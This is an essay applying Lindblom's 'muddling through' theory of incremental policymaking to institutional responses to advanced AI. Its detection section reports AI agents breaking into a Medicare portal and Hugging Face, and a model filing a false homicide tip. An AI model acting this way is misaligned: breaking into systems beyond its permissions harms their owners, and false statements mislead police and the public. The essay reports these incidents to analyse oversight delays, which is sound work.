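# Incrementalism and "muddling through" as a model of how institutions will respond to advanced AI

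## What "muddling through" means and how it applies to advanced AI

"Muddling through" means making policy by partial, reactive steps that officials keep revising. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the phrase its technical meaning in 1959. He contrasted it with the textbook ideal, in which a government defines all its goals, surveys every option and picks the best. According to incrementalism, the theory that grew out of this contrast, policy changes mostly by small departures from existing policy. Writers on artificial intelligence now use the same ideas to describe how governments and companies respond to AI, and to argue about whether these responses can keep up with the technology.

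Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. A thorough administrator would first list every value that inflation affects, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the safety of small savings, and the avoidance of a stock market crash, and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other. The administrator would then list every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets altogether to abolishing all public controls, use economic theory to predict what each would do, and choose the one that yields the most value. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts from the fundamentals every time. It can also be called the comprehensive method.

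Lindblom thought a real administrator does something much more modest. The administrator tries to keep prices level, perhaps without losing too many jobs, and ignores most other social values. Only a handful of policies come to mind, nearly all familiar from earlier disputes. The administrator compares them only where they differ, asking, for example, whether saving slightly more jobs is worth slightly more inflation. Theory is too coarse to settle the matter, so the administrator relies on the record of similar small steps in the past, picks a policy, sees what happens and expects to face the same problem again before long. Lindblom called this the branch method, or successive limited comparisons.

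The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a course page, sets out Lindblom's five points of contrast, which come to this:

| | Comprehensive method | Successive limited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Analysts settle them before they look at policies | Analysts work them out while choosing between policies |
| Means and ends | Fix the end, then look for the means | Ends and means come as a package, so the separation often fails |
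| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about why |
| Scope | Every important factor | Some important outcomes, options and values go unexamined |
| Theory | Heavy reliance | Little reliance, because a run of comparisons does most of the work |

Lindblom's test of a good policy is whether people agree on the policy itself, even if they disagree about its goals. He noted that Congress extended old-age insurance with support from liberals who wanted a stronger welfare system and conservatives who wanted unions to stop pressing for private pensions. The two sides could never have agreed on how to rank their goals, but they didn't need to in order to support the same policy.

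Lindblom defends leaving important outcomes unexamined in the part of his article that begins under the heading *Relevance as Well as Realism*. He argues that the comprehensive method also leaves things out, because nobody can examine everything, but does so by accident. Officials who stick to small changes can at least choose what to ignore and hope that some other agency is looking after it.

### What Lindblom separated in 1979

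Readers took "incrementalism" to mean several things at once. Lindblom distinguished these meanings twenty years later in a follow-up article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*.

Small-step politics describes what governments do, such as changing a law a little at a time, whatever study lies behind the change. Small-step analysis describes what officials look at before they act. Either can occur without the other, since a ministry can spend years on exhaustive study and then amend one clause, while a parliament can pass a sweeping act after almost no study. "Small" refers to the size of each change, not the speed. Lindblom pointed out that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one.

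Partisan mutual adjustment is different again. It is coordination with no coordinator: many parties with their own aims bargain with and react to one another, and a policy comes out of it. Lindblom's example in 1959 was the distribution of income in the United States. No part of the government took an overview of it. Farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies each pushed at their own piece, and a policy emerged anyway. (Lindblom later came to doubt how fair such bargaining could be, given the power of business.)

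Small-step analysis comes in three forms. Simple incremental analysis considers only options slightly different from the present policy. Disjointed incrementalism combines that restriction with several other shortcuts. Strategic analysis, the broadest form and the one Lindblom came to recommend, uses any set of shortcuts that analysts choose deliberately because the problem is too complex to solve completely.

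The name "disjointed incrementalism" goes back to *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), which Lindblom wrote with the philosopher David Braybrooke. In the 1979 version it consists of six habits:

1. Officials consider only a few policies, most of them fairly familiar.
2. They work out their goals and the facts of the problem together, not in sequence.
3. They pay more attention to ills they want to remedy than to ideals they want to reach.
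4. They try something, see what goes wrong and try a revised version.
5. They examine only some of the important consequences of each option.
6. Many participants, each with a stake in the result, share out the work of analysis.

The six habits support one another. Ignoring consequences would be reckless for an agency that acted alone and only once, but it is less so when other participants are watching for what the agency missed and the policy will be revised again. *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, a reassessment by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, concludes that disjointed incrementalism, which combines all six, has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy. Its separate habits still thrive in many applied fields, often alongside the formal optimization that Lindblom's administrator avoided. Bendor also finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has grown stronger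 with time.

### The premise: bounded rationality

All of this rests on an idea from Herbert Simon. Economists had long reasoned about an imaginary person with complete information about the options, perfect foresight about their consequences and the ability to calculate which one is best. Simon wanted to replace that person with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this proposal. Such a decision-maker will often "satisfice", meaning stop at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Braybrooke and Lindblom applied the point to governments and gave four reasons why officials cannot use the comprehensive method: they have limited intellectual capacity, they have limited knowledge, they cannot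 combine everyone's welfare into one consistent scale, and they cannot separate questions of fact from questions of value.

People with limited knowledge don't necessarily move cautiously. *Assessing incrementalism*, a journal article written half a century after Lindblom's, points out that an official who knows little, faces a crisis and wants to look decisive may well gamble on a large move. In Lindblom's account, much of the caution came from the many competing interests that blocked such moves. So bounded rationality explains why comprehensive planning fails, but whether small steps take its place depends on the politics.

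### A description, a recommendation and a forecast

"Muddling through" can be a description of how institutions act, a recommendation for how they should act, or, for AI, a forecast of how they will act. Lindblom made the first two claims in *Relevance as Well as Realism*. He wrote that democracies change their policies "almost entirely through incremental adjustments", and he advised officials to stay close to present policy to get the most out of what they know.

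Muddling through can be recommended to an institution without describing how it officially works, as in American weapons-buying. Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post on defence procurement, quotes Lindblom with approval and complains that the Pentagon does the reverse. Once a program passes the Milestone B review, its managers have to treat requirements, costs and upkeep as settled for decades ahead. The post adds that they still learn as they go, but only surreptitiously, by presenting each change as a technical or cost problem in carrying out the original plan.

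Incrementalism has some direct support as a description of AI policy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) uses Lindblom and Simon to explain how American states form AI policy, and its account of federal policy shows the same pattern. In December 2020 the federal government required agencies to keep inventories of the AI they used. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. Each time, the government changed parts of the existing policy rather than starting again.

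Some writers also recommend muddling through. In *The AI Future*, a commentary that the Cato Institute republished, Frazier (2026) argues for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance" as the middle course between predictions of doom and of endless prosperity.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects "a chaotic, iterative process" in which institutions revise their decisions as the facts change. He points to a shift in AI safety. Two or three years earlier, he says, the consensus favoured including alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) in the data that models learn from. The emerging view is that it should be left out, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A government that had written the earlier consensus into law would now want to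 amend it. But Watney also says that wise institutions should not be "staid and incrementalist", and should be ready to take steps within a couple of years that would seem radical today.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. A long record of small steps on unemployment benefits is evidence that legislatures tend to act incrementally. It is weaker evidence that they will do so when the subject changes every few months, and it is no evidence that they should.

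### Muddling is not the same as succeeding

As a technical term, "muddling through" does not imply eventual success, as it does in everyday English. An institution can revise its policy step by step, in an orderly way, and still fail the people the policy is for.

North Carolina shows that AI policy can advance steadily before it gives people a way to contest decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council before and after its July 2026 roadmap, and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. They found that North Carolina's duties to make its own AI systems visible to the state were already in effect. Agencies also had a duty to notify people whom AI might affect, but under the terms of the document creating it, that duty gives nobody an enforceable right. Ways to challenge or correct an AI-influenced decision were still only advisory. The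 roadmap assigns owners and dates to the missing pieces, so they may yet be put in place, and Gaikwad and colleagues treat the process as incomplete rather than as a failure. In the meantime, a person wrongly denied benefits by an AI-assisted decision has no binding AI-specific procedure to use.

Muddling through also differs from doing nothing. *Lindblom's lament*, an article on the pull of the status quo, observes that incrementalism implies at least some change, and that Lindblom spent little time on the case where none occurs. A regulator that looks for better options only near its present policy is doing what theorists call local search, but one that never looks isn't muddling through, so its stability and neglect can't be counted for or against incrementalism.

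### The institutions and the technology

The institutions that matter for advanced AI include legislatures, government agencies, courts, international bodies and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). Developers decide which models to release, what tests to run first and what to do when a test goes badly, and they revise their rules as they go. Watney counts them as institutions for the same reason, along with outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

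"Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that are among the most capable in existence, plus the more capable ones that developers are trying to build. A model that can write software, do research and operate a computer with little supervision qualifies, but a spam filter doesn't.

As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the turn of the year, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50 percent success rate. Two years earlier the figure had been two minutes, which implies about seven doublings, or one every three to four months. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. At that pace, task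 length would double about eleven times while a similar law was being passed. This is a rough rate from two points, and the length of a software task does not measure harm. Still, it explains why the forecast matters. If institutions respond by trial and correction, the AI they are responding to may be quite different by the time each correction takes effect. Developers also use AI to write much of the code for its successors, and Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of a self-reinforcing loop of improvement starting within one to two years.

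### What the theory needs in order to work

Lindblom, who never claimed that small steps work everywhere, gave four reasons why they avoid serious lasting mistakes, in a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes. Officials know from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. They don't have to make big jumps that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can test the prediction behind each step when they take the next one. And they can often remedy an error fairly quickly.

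He also argued that in a society like the United States almost every interest has a "watchdog", a group or agency that will prevent or repair damage to it. He conceded that not every watchdog is powerful enough, and that one agency might destroy something of value before another could step in. *Assessing incrementalism* adds that the theory assumes governments can reverse their decisions, which later research on path dependency (the way early choices make it harder to change course later) has challenged.

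In an early definition from 1953, Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl counted larger changes as incremental if officials understood their consequences about as well as those of existing policy. This standard depends on how predictable a change is, so even a tiny amendment to a rule about AI could fail to qualify if the systems it governs are new.

Put as requirements on the world, these arguments come to five conditions:

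- Present policy is a usable starting point, close enough to the new problem that experience with it helps to predict what a small change would do.
- Corrections take effect in time, before the error has spread or the technology has made the remedy obsolete.
- Many watchdogs exist, and they have enough information and power to be effective.
- Officials notice warnings and act on them.
- Errors are survivable, so that after a serious mistake someone is still in a position to try again.

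## How small comparisons produce policy

In successive limited comparisons, each decision sets the starting point for the next. When a complaint arises about a particular harm, officials weigh two or three small changes to the existing rule and settle on one that other agencies and interest groups will accept. The next complaint is about the amended rule. According to Texas Politics' teaching page *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom favoured this method because officials work faster when they analyse only practical options, and because the result suits a broad enough set of constituents.

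China's AI rules are a good place to watch the cycle, because the government has gone round it several times in a few years.

### China's AI rules

The sequence began before most people thought of such rules as AI policy. In 2018 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered security assessments for online services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Rules in force from January 2020 required labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning. Regulators have kept reusing both ideas in later rules.

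| In force | Subject | Taken from earlier rules | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Security assessments for services that can sway opinion | A registry of algorithms, and a right to switch off personalised feeds |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio or video that software generates or alters | The registry, the assessments and the labels | Consent from people whose face or voice a user edits |
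| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | The registry, the assessments and the deep synthesis labels | Wider duties about training data and about what models produce |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | The label duties of January 2023 | Detailed formats, including labels in a file's metadata, and checks by platforms |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The law of 2017 | An article on AI research, computing power, ethics and risk monitoring |

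The August 2023 step shows the whole cycle. The rule then in force covered deep synthesis, and the regulator had published it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already applied to machine-written text, but it dealt mainly with fakes and contained little about what a chatbot might tell millions of people.

In April 2023 the regulator published a draft for comment. It would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Under the final version, published in July, they only had to take effective measures to improve the data. It also dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems not offered to the public in mainland China. Officials may have considered other options, but outsiders can see only three: leaving the deep synthesis rule as it was, adopting the strict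 draft or adopting the softer version. The two texts differed mainly in how much of the burden they placed on developers.

Seven agencies signed the final measures, including the economic planning commission, the science ministry and the police. The agencies want different things from AI, and the measures don't rank their goals. The measures commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security, which each agency can interpret in its own way. Lindblom saw the same kind of agreement in Congress over old-age insurance.

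The new rule then became the starting point for the next change. Providers already had to label AI-generated content, but the earlier texts left the details open, so the 2025 measures specified the labels and required platforms to check uploaded files for them. At the start of 2026, the regulator was also taking comments on a draft about chatbots that imitate human companions. Among other things, the draft proposed a duty to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

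For a while China seemed to be heading for something more comprehensive. Its cabinet, the State Council, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan omitted the law, and the government kept adding narrower rules.

### Small steps without pluralism

Lindblom limited an early version of his theory to the United States and other stable, deeply rooted democracies. He made no claim about countries like China, as the political scientist Yehezkel Dror pointed out in a 1964 critique, included in Aguilar Villanueva's Spanish-language anthology *La hechura de las políticas* (1992). *Assessing incrementalism* lists the American political system as one of the theory's five basic assumptions and finds that globalisation and the culture wars have made that assumption untenable.

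The Chinese sequence suggests that incremental policymaking does not require competitive elections or independent courts. It also shows some bargaining, since regulators softened the text between April and July 2023 after companies and researchers had commented. But a 2017 State Council plan had set 2025 as the date for an initial system of AI laws and regulations, so some of what looks like muddling through may have been scheduled.

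China's leaders can also take very large steps. In July 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry within months. Nobody could have vetoed a similar move on AI, so their caution there probably comes more from uncertainty about a new technology and a wish to keep the AI industry growing than from the competing interests that held back Lindblom's officials.

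China lacks most of the watchdogs that were supposed to make small steps safe. Agencies can defend their own interests against one another, but users whose speech the rules restrict have no opposition party or free press to take up their case. The sequence is good evidence that incrementalism describes policy outside pluralist democracies, but much weaker evidence that it corrects mistakes there.

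The rules have also stayed close to their starting point, the control of information, though each step was sensible given the last one. The registry and the assessments apply to services that can sway public opinion. A company that uses a model only in-house, to write software or do research, falls outside the generative AI measures however capable the model is.

### Local search as hill climbing

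Local search is like climbing in a landscape where each point is a possible policy and its height shows how well that policy works. Officials look only at neighbouring points, move to a higher one, and repeat until every neighbour is lower. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, they reach the top however small their steps, but if it has several hills, they may stop on a minor one and never learn that a higher one exists.

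Suppose a government can do any of three things about powerful AI models: make developers publish their safety tests, hire its own experts to test the models, and let officials block a release. The scores below are invented.

| Published tests | Government experts | Power to block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | No | 45 |
| No | Yes | No | 35 |
| No | No | Yes | 38 |
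| Yes | Yes | No | 42 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 43 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 |

A government with none of the three measures scores 40, and the only single change that helps is requiring publication, which raises the score to 45. Adding experts next lowers it to 42, because they cost money and have no power to change a decision. Adding the power to block instead lowers it to 43, because officials without experts use it badly. An official who makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stops at 45, even though all three measures together would score 70. Someone willing to add experts and the power to block at the same time would get there immediately.

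Small comparisons run into trouble when the value of one measure depends on others. In *Dealing with Complexity*, Baumann and Siggelkow simulate design teams that make a series of yes-or-no choices, where each choice's contribution depends on the others. With eight choices there are 256 possible designs, but a team considers only the eight that differ from its present one in a single choice. The teams improve their designs until they reach a "sticking point", where no single change helps.

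Baumann and Siggelkow find in a simulation that teams can do better by starting with part of a system and adding the rest in stages. Team New Zealand designed an America's Cup yacht this way, working first on the hull, with only simple variations of the keel, and leaving the mast and sails for later. In the simulation, the method works best when the team starts with a large part and makes smaller additions afterwards, and when the most influential choices come first. For AI policy, this would mean deciding who may inspect a model before choosing the format of the inspection report.

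However, searching in stages takes longer, and under time pressure it can lose its advantage over considering everything at once. The simulated landscape also stays fixed while the teams search. Advances in AI change how well each policy works, so a government may be refining a policy that is becoming less effective.

If a government's goals stay fixed, choosing only small improvements never makes policy worse by those goals. But new officials may have different goals, and their changes can make policy worse by the old ones. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in a 1967 article, also in Aguilar Villanueva's anthology, that nothing in incrementalism makes small steps add up, so they may lead back to where they started. American federal policy on agencies' use of AI partly returned to its starting point when the 2025 memorandum removed the notice and opt-out provisions that the 2024 memorandum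 had introduced.

### Bendor's test of the argument

After decades of inconclusive debate over whether muddling through works, Bendor (1995) turned the theory into a formal model in *A Model of Muddling Through*. He separates three claims that Lindblom had defended together: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, that it helps to have several decision-makers working on it, and, most famously, that it helps to search close to present policy. He then derives when each claim holds for policymakers of limited rationality, with and without conflict between policy domains.

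The first two claims hold if there is no such conflict, or if it takes certain forms. They rest on the odds of succeeding over several tries. Suppose an agency has a 30 percent chance of finding an improvement each time it tries, and keeps whatever works. Although each try will probably fail, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Three agencies that try once each have a 66 percent chance between them.

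Even these claims fail under other kinds of conflict, which Bendor considers just as realistic. An industry ministry might make a change that raises industry's score by 3 points and lowers security's by 5. A security ministry might then respond with a change that raises security's score by 3 and lowers industry's by 5. Each ministry has made an improvement by its own standard, but both domains are now 2 points worse off. After ten such rounds, both are down 20. Further rounds would add to the losses, as would a third ministry that behaved the same way. AI policy has many possible conflicts of this kind. For example, publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can help competition and research but make misuse harder to prevent.

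The claim that searching nearby is an advantage is the weakest of the three, and Bendor finds it invalid in many plausible situations. Lindblom argued that officials can predict the effects of small changes better than those of large ones, which is often true. But small changes also tend to make small differences, which are hard to detect.

A calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a modest change would improve matters by 1 point, and an official's estimate of the improvement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The official will correctly judge it an improvement about 69 percent of the time. If a bolder change would bring 4 points and the error stays the same, the figure rises to 98 percent. If the error also grows fourfold, it falls back to 69 percent. The small change is easier to judge only when error grows faster than benefit. That may well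 happen with new technology, but someone who recommends small steps has to show that it does. (Bendor's result doesn't mean that large steps are usually better, either. It removes a general guarantee.)

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, called Lindblom's article "a spent intellectual force", although it had more than 8,400 citations on Google Scholar. Bendor singled out a "Big Three" among the separate habits that still thrived: local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds. They did especially well in computer science and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run complex operations).

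Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, describes the toolkit that Bendor would replace the theory with. It adds decomposition, imitation and recombination to the Big Three, and lets people use each tool separately. Bendor's example is a hospital whose patients miss appointments. Local search might lead it to send reminders 24 hours ahead instead of 72, but would be unlikely to lead it to offer on-site childcare, an idea that Bendor's imaginary team borrows from exercise clubs. Similarly, a regulator that can't improve its policy through small changes, even though better policies exist, can look at what aviation or banking regulators do without having to study every possible policy.

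### Dror's conditions

Dror argued in 1964 that small steps are good enough only when three conditions hold at the same time. Present policies must produce broadly satisfactory results, so that modest improvements are sufficient. The problems must stay much the same over time, and so must the means of dealing with them.

Dror used "satisfactory" to mean satisfactory to policymakers and the social groups they depend on. China's leaders may well be satisfied with rules that kept chatbots within political limits while the industry grew. A person in North Carolina with no binding way to contest an AI-assisted decision has less reason to be satisfied, but may also have less influence. Policy on the most capable models is hard to judge by this standard. The worst harms people fear from them have not happened, but that does not show whether present policy could handle much stronger systems.

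How much a problem stays the same over time depends on the harm. Faked videos were much the same problem in 2025 as in 2020, so China could keep refining one set of labeling rules. Systems that carry out long tasks by themselves are a much newer problem. Rules about what a model may tell the public offer little guidance on what it may do with access to a company's computers.

The means are partly continuous, since registries, inspections and fines work much as they always have, but technical safeguards change faster. In Watney's example, expert opinion on alignment research in training data reversed within about three years. Dror's conditions therefore roughly hold for deepfakes and for many uses of AI in public services, but for the most capable systems the second condition fails and the other two are doubtful.

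Dror also attacked Lindblom's test of a good policy, which is that people agree on it. When conditions are stable, everyone knows roughly what a policy will do, so one they all accept is unlikely to be a disaster. When change is rapid, they may all accept a catastrophic policy because none of them knows what it will do. It can then be easier to agree on a goal, such as raising output per head by two percent a year, than on a policy, because nobody has the experience needed to judge the policies. In at least one case, governments have agreed on goals for AI before policies. In 2019, 42 countries endorsed the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, when hardly any of them had agreed on binding measures even at home. Those principles were much vaguer than Dror's goal, though, which made them easier to accept.

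Dror still wanted agreement, but only after a serious look at the consequences. His example was American defence policy, where analysts working for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara examined and rejected decisions that experienced officers had endorsed.

Dror also objected that Lindblom's theory gives officials a respectable reason to make no effort. Organisations already search for as few alternatives as they can, he argued, so nobody needs to warn them against excessive thoroughness. He thought the comprehensive ideal at least pushes officials a little beyond their routine. He proposed that officials first decide whether a problem calls for minimal risk or for innovation, and use successive limited comparisons only when it calls for minimal risk.

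### Lindblom's reply

Lindblom replied to Dror in *Contexts for Change and Strategy* (1964), a two-page article in *Public Administration Review*, and gave a fuller answer in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. The later article argued that governments can take small steps quickly because such steps provoke less opposition and carry less risk for officials. Lindblom blamed the inertia of American politics on its many veto points, which block small changes as well as large ones. A problem's size or urgency does not make it easier to analyse completely, so officials who face a big or urgent problem should get better at incremental analysis instead of giving it up.

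Governments can take small steps quickly, which is a good answer to the charge of inertia. China's government, for example, brought four sets of AI rules into force in three and a half years, and few legislatures could have passed one comprehensive law and amended it three times in that period. Speed is a weaker answer to the point about continuity. If past steps no longer help officials predict the next one, taking steps faster means making more guesses, and officials can learn between guesses only if the results arrive soon enough.

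Lindblom also treated "incremental" as a matter of degree. *Incrementalism and Implementation*, a set of lecture notes from Harding University, illustrates this with monetary policy. Raising or lowering the central bank's discount rate is extremely incremental. The original decision to use that rate to control money was modestly incremental, and the creation of the Federal Reserve was less so, but still incremental. Abolishing money would not be. If founding a central bank counts as incremental, founding an agency to license AI models might too, and Dror's disagreement with Lindblom is then partly about what the word means.

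### Policies with a minimum size

Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, raised an objection to incrementalism that taking small steps faster doesn't answer. Schulman argued that some policies are indivisible, whereas political scientists had assumed that governments can provide any policy in larger or smaller amounts. The paper's case was manned space exploration, where half the money for a Moon landing doesn't produce a landing. NASA's budget had to rise to more than four percent of federal spending in the mid-1960s before the Apollo programme could deliver what President Kennedy had promised. Although the commitment had to be large, the engineers worked step by step within it, with one-man flights, then two-man flights, then tests in lunar orbit.

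Dror (1969), in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, argued that improvements to government have to reach a critical threshold before they affect the whole system, and that the system's other parts can neutralise smaller ones. The government experts in the table above, who test models but can't influence a decision, are an example.

Many AI measures have no such threshold. If a law requires companies to report incidents, each additional company adds information, as does each additional audit. Labels have a small threshold, because a label hidden in a file's metadata doesn't help the public until a platform reads it, and platforms have little reason to look for labels that nobody adds. In 2025, China addressed this by placing duties on the services that add labels and the platforms that read them at the same time.

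How much a security improvement helps protect model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Every improvement deters some amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service will look for the weakest point, so strong protection in nine places out of ten may achieve very little against it. Similarly, officials can use an emergency power to shut down a dangerous system only if they can recognise the danger, know where the system is running and can reach whoever operates it.

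An international limit on training the most powerful models comes closest to the Apollo program. If one country with enough chips and skilled people stays outside, the others give up the benefits of training these models and the danger remains. Only a few countries can train such models, so not every country has to join, but nearly all of those few do.

A trial run can also mislead officials about such measures. They will want to start small, perhaps with a testing office of ten people or an agreement among three friendly governments. If the trial achieves nothing, they may conclude that the idea is bad, when the trial was too small to work.

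## Whether corrections arrive in time

A policy big enough to work can still come too late. Lindblom's case for small steps assumes that officials can often remedy an error fairly quickly. It therefore depends on the correction lag, which is the time from an error's first effects until a remedy is in force. During that time, someone has to detect the error, someone with authority has to decide how to respond, and people have to carry out the decision.

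The pacing problem is scholars' term for the worry that technology changes faster than the institutions governing it. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, trace it to work by David Collingridge in 1980 and by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The related Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody can foresee its effects, but difficult to change once those effects are plain. Institutions that muddle through face the second half of the dilemma because they wait for effects before they act. Amin and colleagues draw the common contrast between exponential AI and "linear" institutions, but this doesn't show how long a correction takes, which can only be worked out from dates.

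### Detection

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Without an account or password, it made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, includes a timeline that shows where the delays occurred.

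| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 89 |
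| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

About 60 percent of those 96 days passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. It then investigated for nearly four more weeks. The company says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government did not read the email at first, and took 12 days to ask a question about it. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays in Canberra, based on officials' own emails and texts.

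OpenAI reviewed its old activity only because of a second incident in July, without which the June one might have stayed hidden much longer. In the July incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, during a test of how much damage they could do as hackers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype among the models involved. That month, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report that an OpenAI agent had spent days hacking a company and that, according to sources, OpenAI did not notice for a week, well after the threat was over.

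In a smaller case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). On 18 July one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case," though it had none (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

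In both cases the developer held the evidence. A false tip from a model looks much like a false tip from a person, and a police department has no way of knowing which tests a company in California ran that day. Lindblom expected watchdogs to notice damage to the interests they guard, but here they depended on the developer that had caused the trouble to tell them about it.

Too much information can also hide an error. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examines how the United States regulated risky technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received thousands of reports a year about minor reactor faults. One report, from the Davis-Besse plant, described a problem similar to the one that later set off the Three Mile Island accident, but it apparently got lost among the others. A regulator that collects AI incident reports could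 easily miss an important warning in the same way.

Three months is quick by historical standards. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence about the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. DDT itself didn't change in those 25 years, so what scientists learned about it still applied. But a finding about an AI model can be out of date when it arrives, because the developer may already have replaced the model.

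### Decision and implementation

Nobody keeps a standard measure of the time between a new AI capability and a law about it. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 allows a rough estimate, because several governments responded to it.

| Official response | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | 30 March 2023 | 120 |
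| China's measures on generative AI take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| The European Union's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 |

The governments acted in roughly the order one would expect from the powers each already had. Italy used existing privacy law. China adapted its rules for other kinds of software, and the American executive order relied partly on a 1950 defence production statute, while the EU had to finish a new law. Officials who already hold a suitable power can skip most of the decision stage.

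They act quickly, but only within a narrow scope. After Italy's order, OpenAI made changes and restored the service in about four weeks, which is a very short implementation time. But the order dealt with personal data and the protection of children, because those were the authority's responsibilities. The same authority could have done little about a model that helped people break into computers.

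China published the draft measures 132 days after ChatGPT's release, finalized them 93 days later and brought them into force 33 days after that. Duties take longer to implement when regulators first have to write technical standards, hire people who understand them and give companies time to comply.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. China's lag was about 38 months if counted from the middle of 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, an earlier model that already wrote fluent text. The figures also measure how quickly governments reacted to the release of a product that had suddenly become famous, not how quickly they corrected an error. Governments might take much longer to reach a decision about a harm that makes no headlines.

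Morone and Woodhouse describe two further sources of delay in the nuclear industry that seem likely to recur with AI. First, many people in the industry believed that proposing a safety improvement would only hurt them, because opponents would take it as proof that existing reactors were unsafe and regulators would then order expensive changes to all of them. An AI developer that proposes a new safeguard takes a similar risk. Second, American utilities ran reactors of several types and generations, partly customised to their sites, so a lesson from one often didn't apply to the next. Likewise, a safeguard that works on one AI company's model may fail on a rival's or on its own next model.

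AI can be corrected faster than reactors when a company runs its model on its own servers, because the company can change the model for every user in an afternoon. If the company has published the weights, it can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

### How fast the target moves

METR's time horizon is the most cited measure of AI progress in this debate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

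METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days for models released since 2023. The second figure is the better guide to the present, but it isn't very firm. METR had estimated 165 days for the same period using its previous set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

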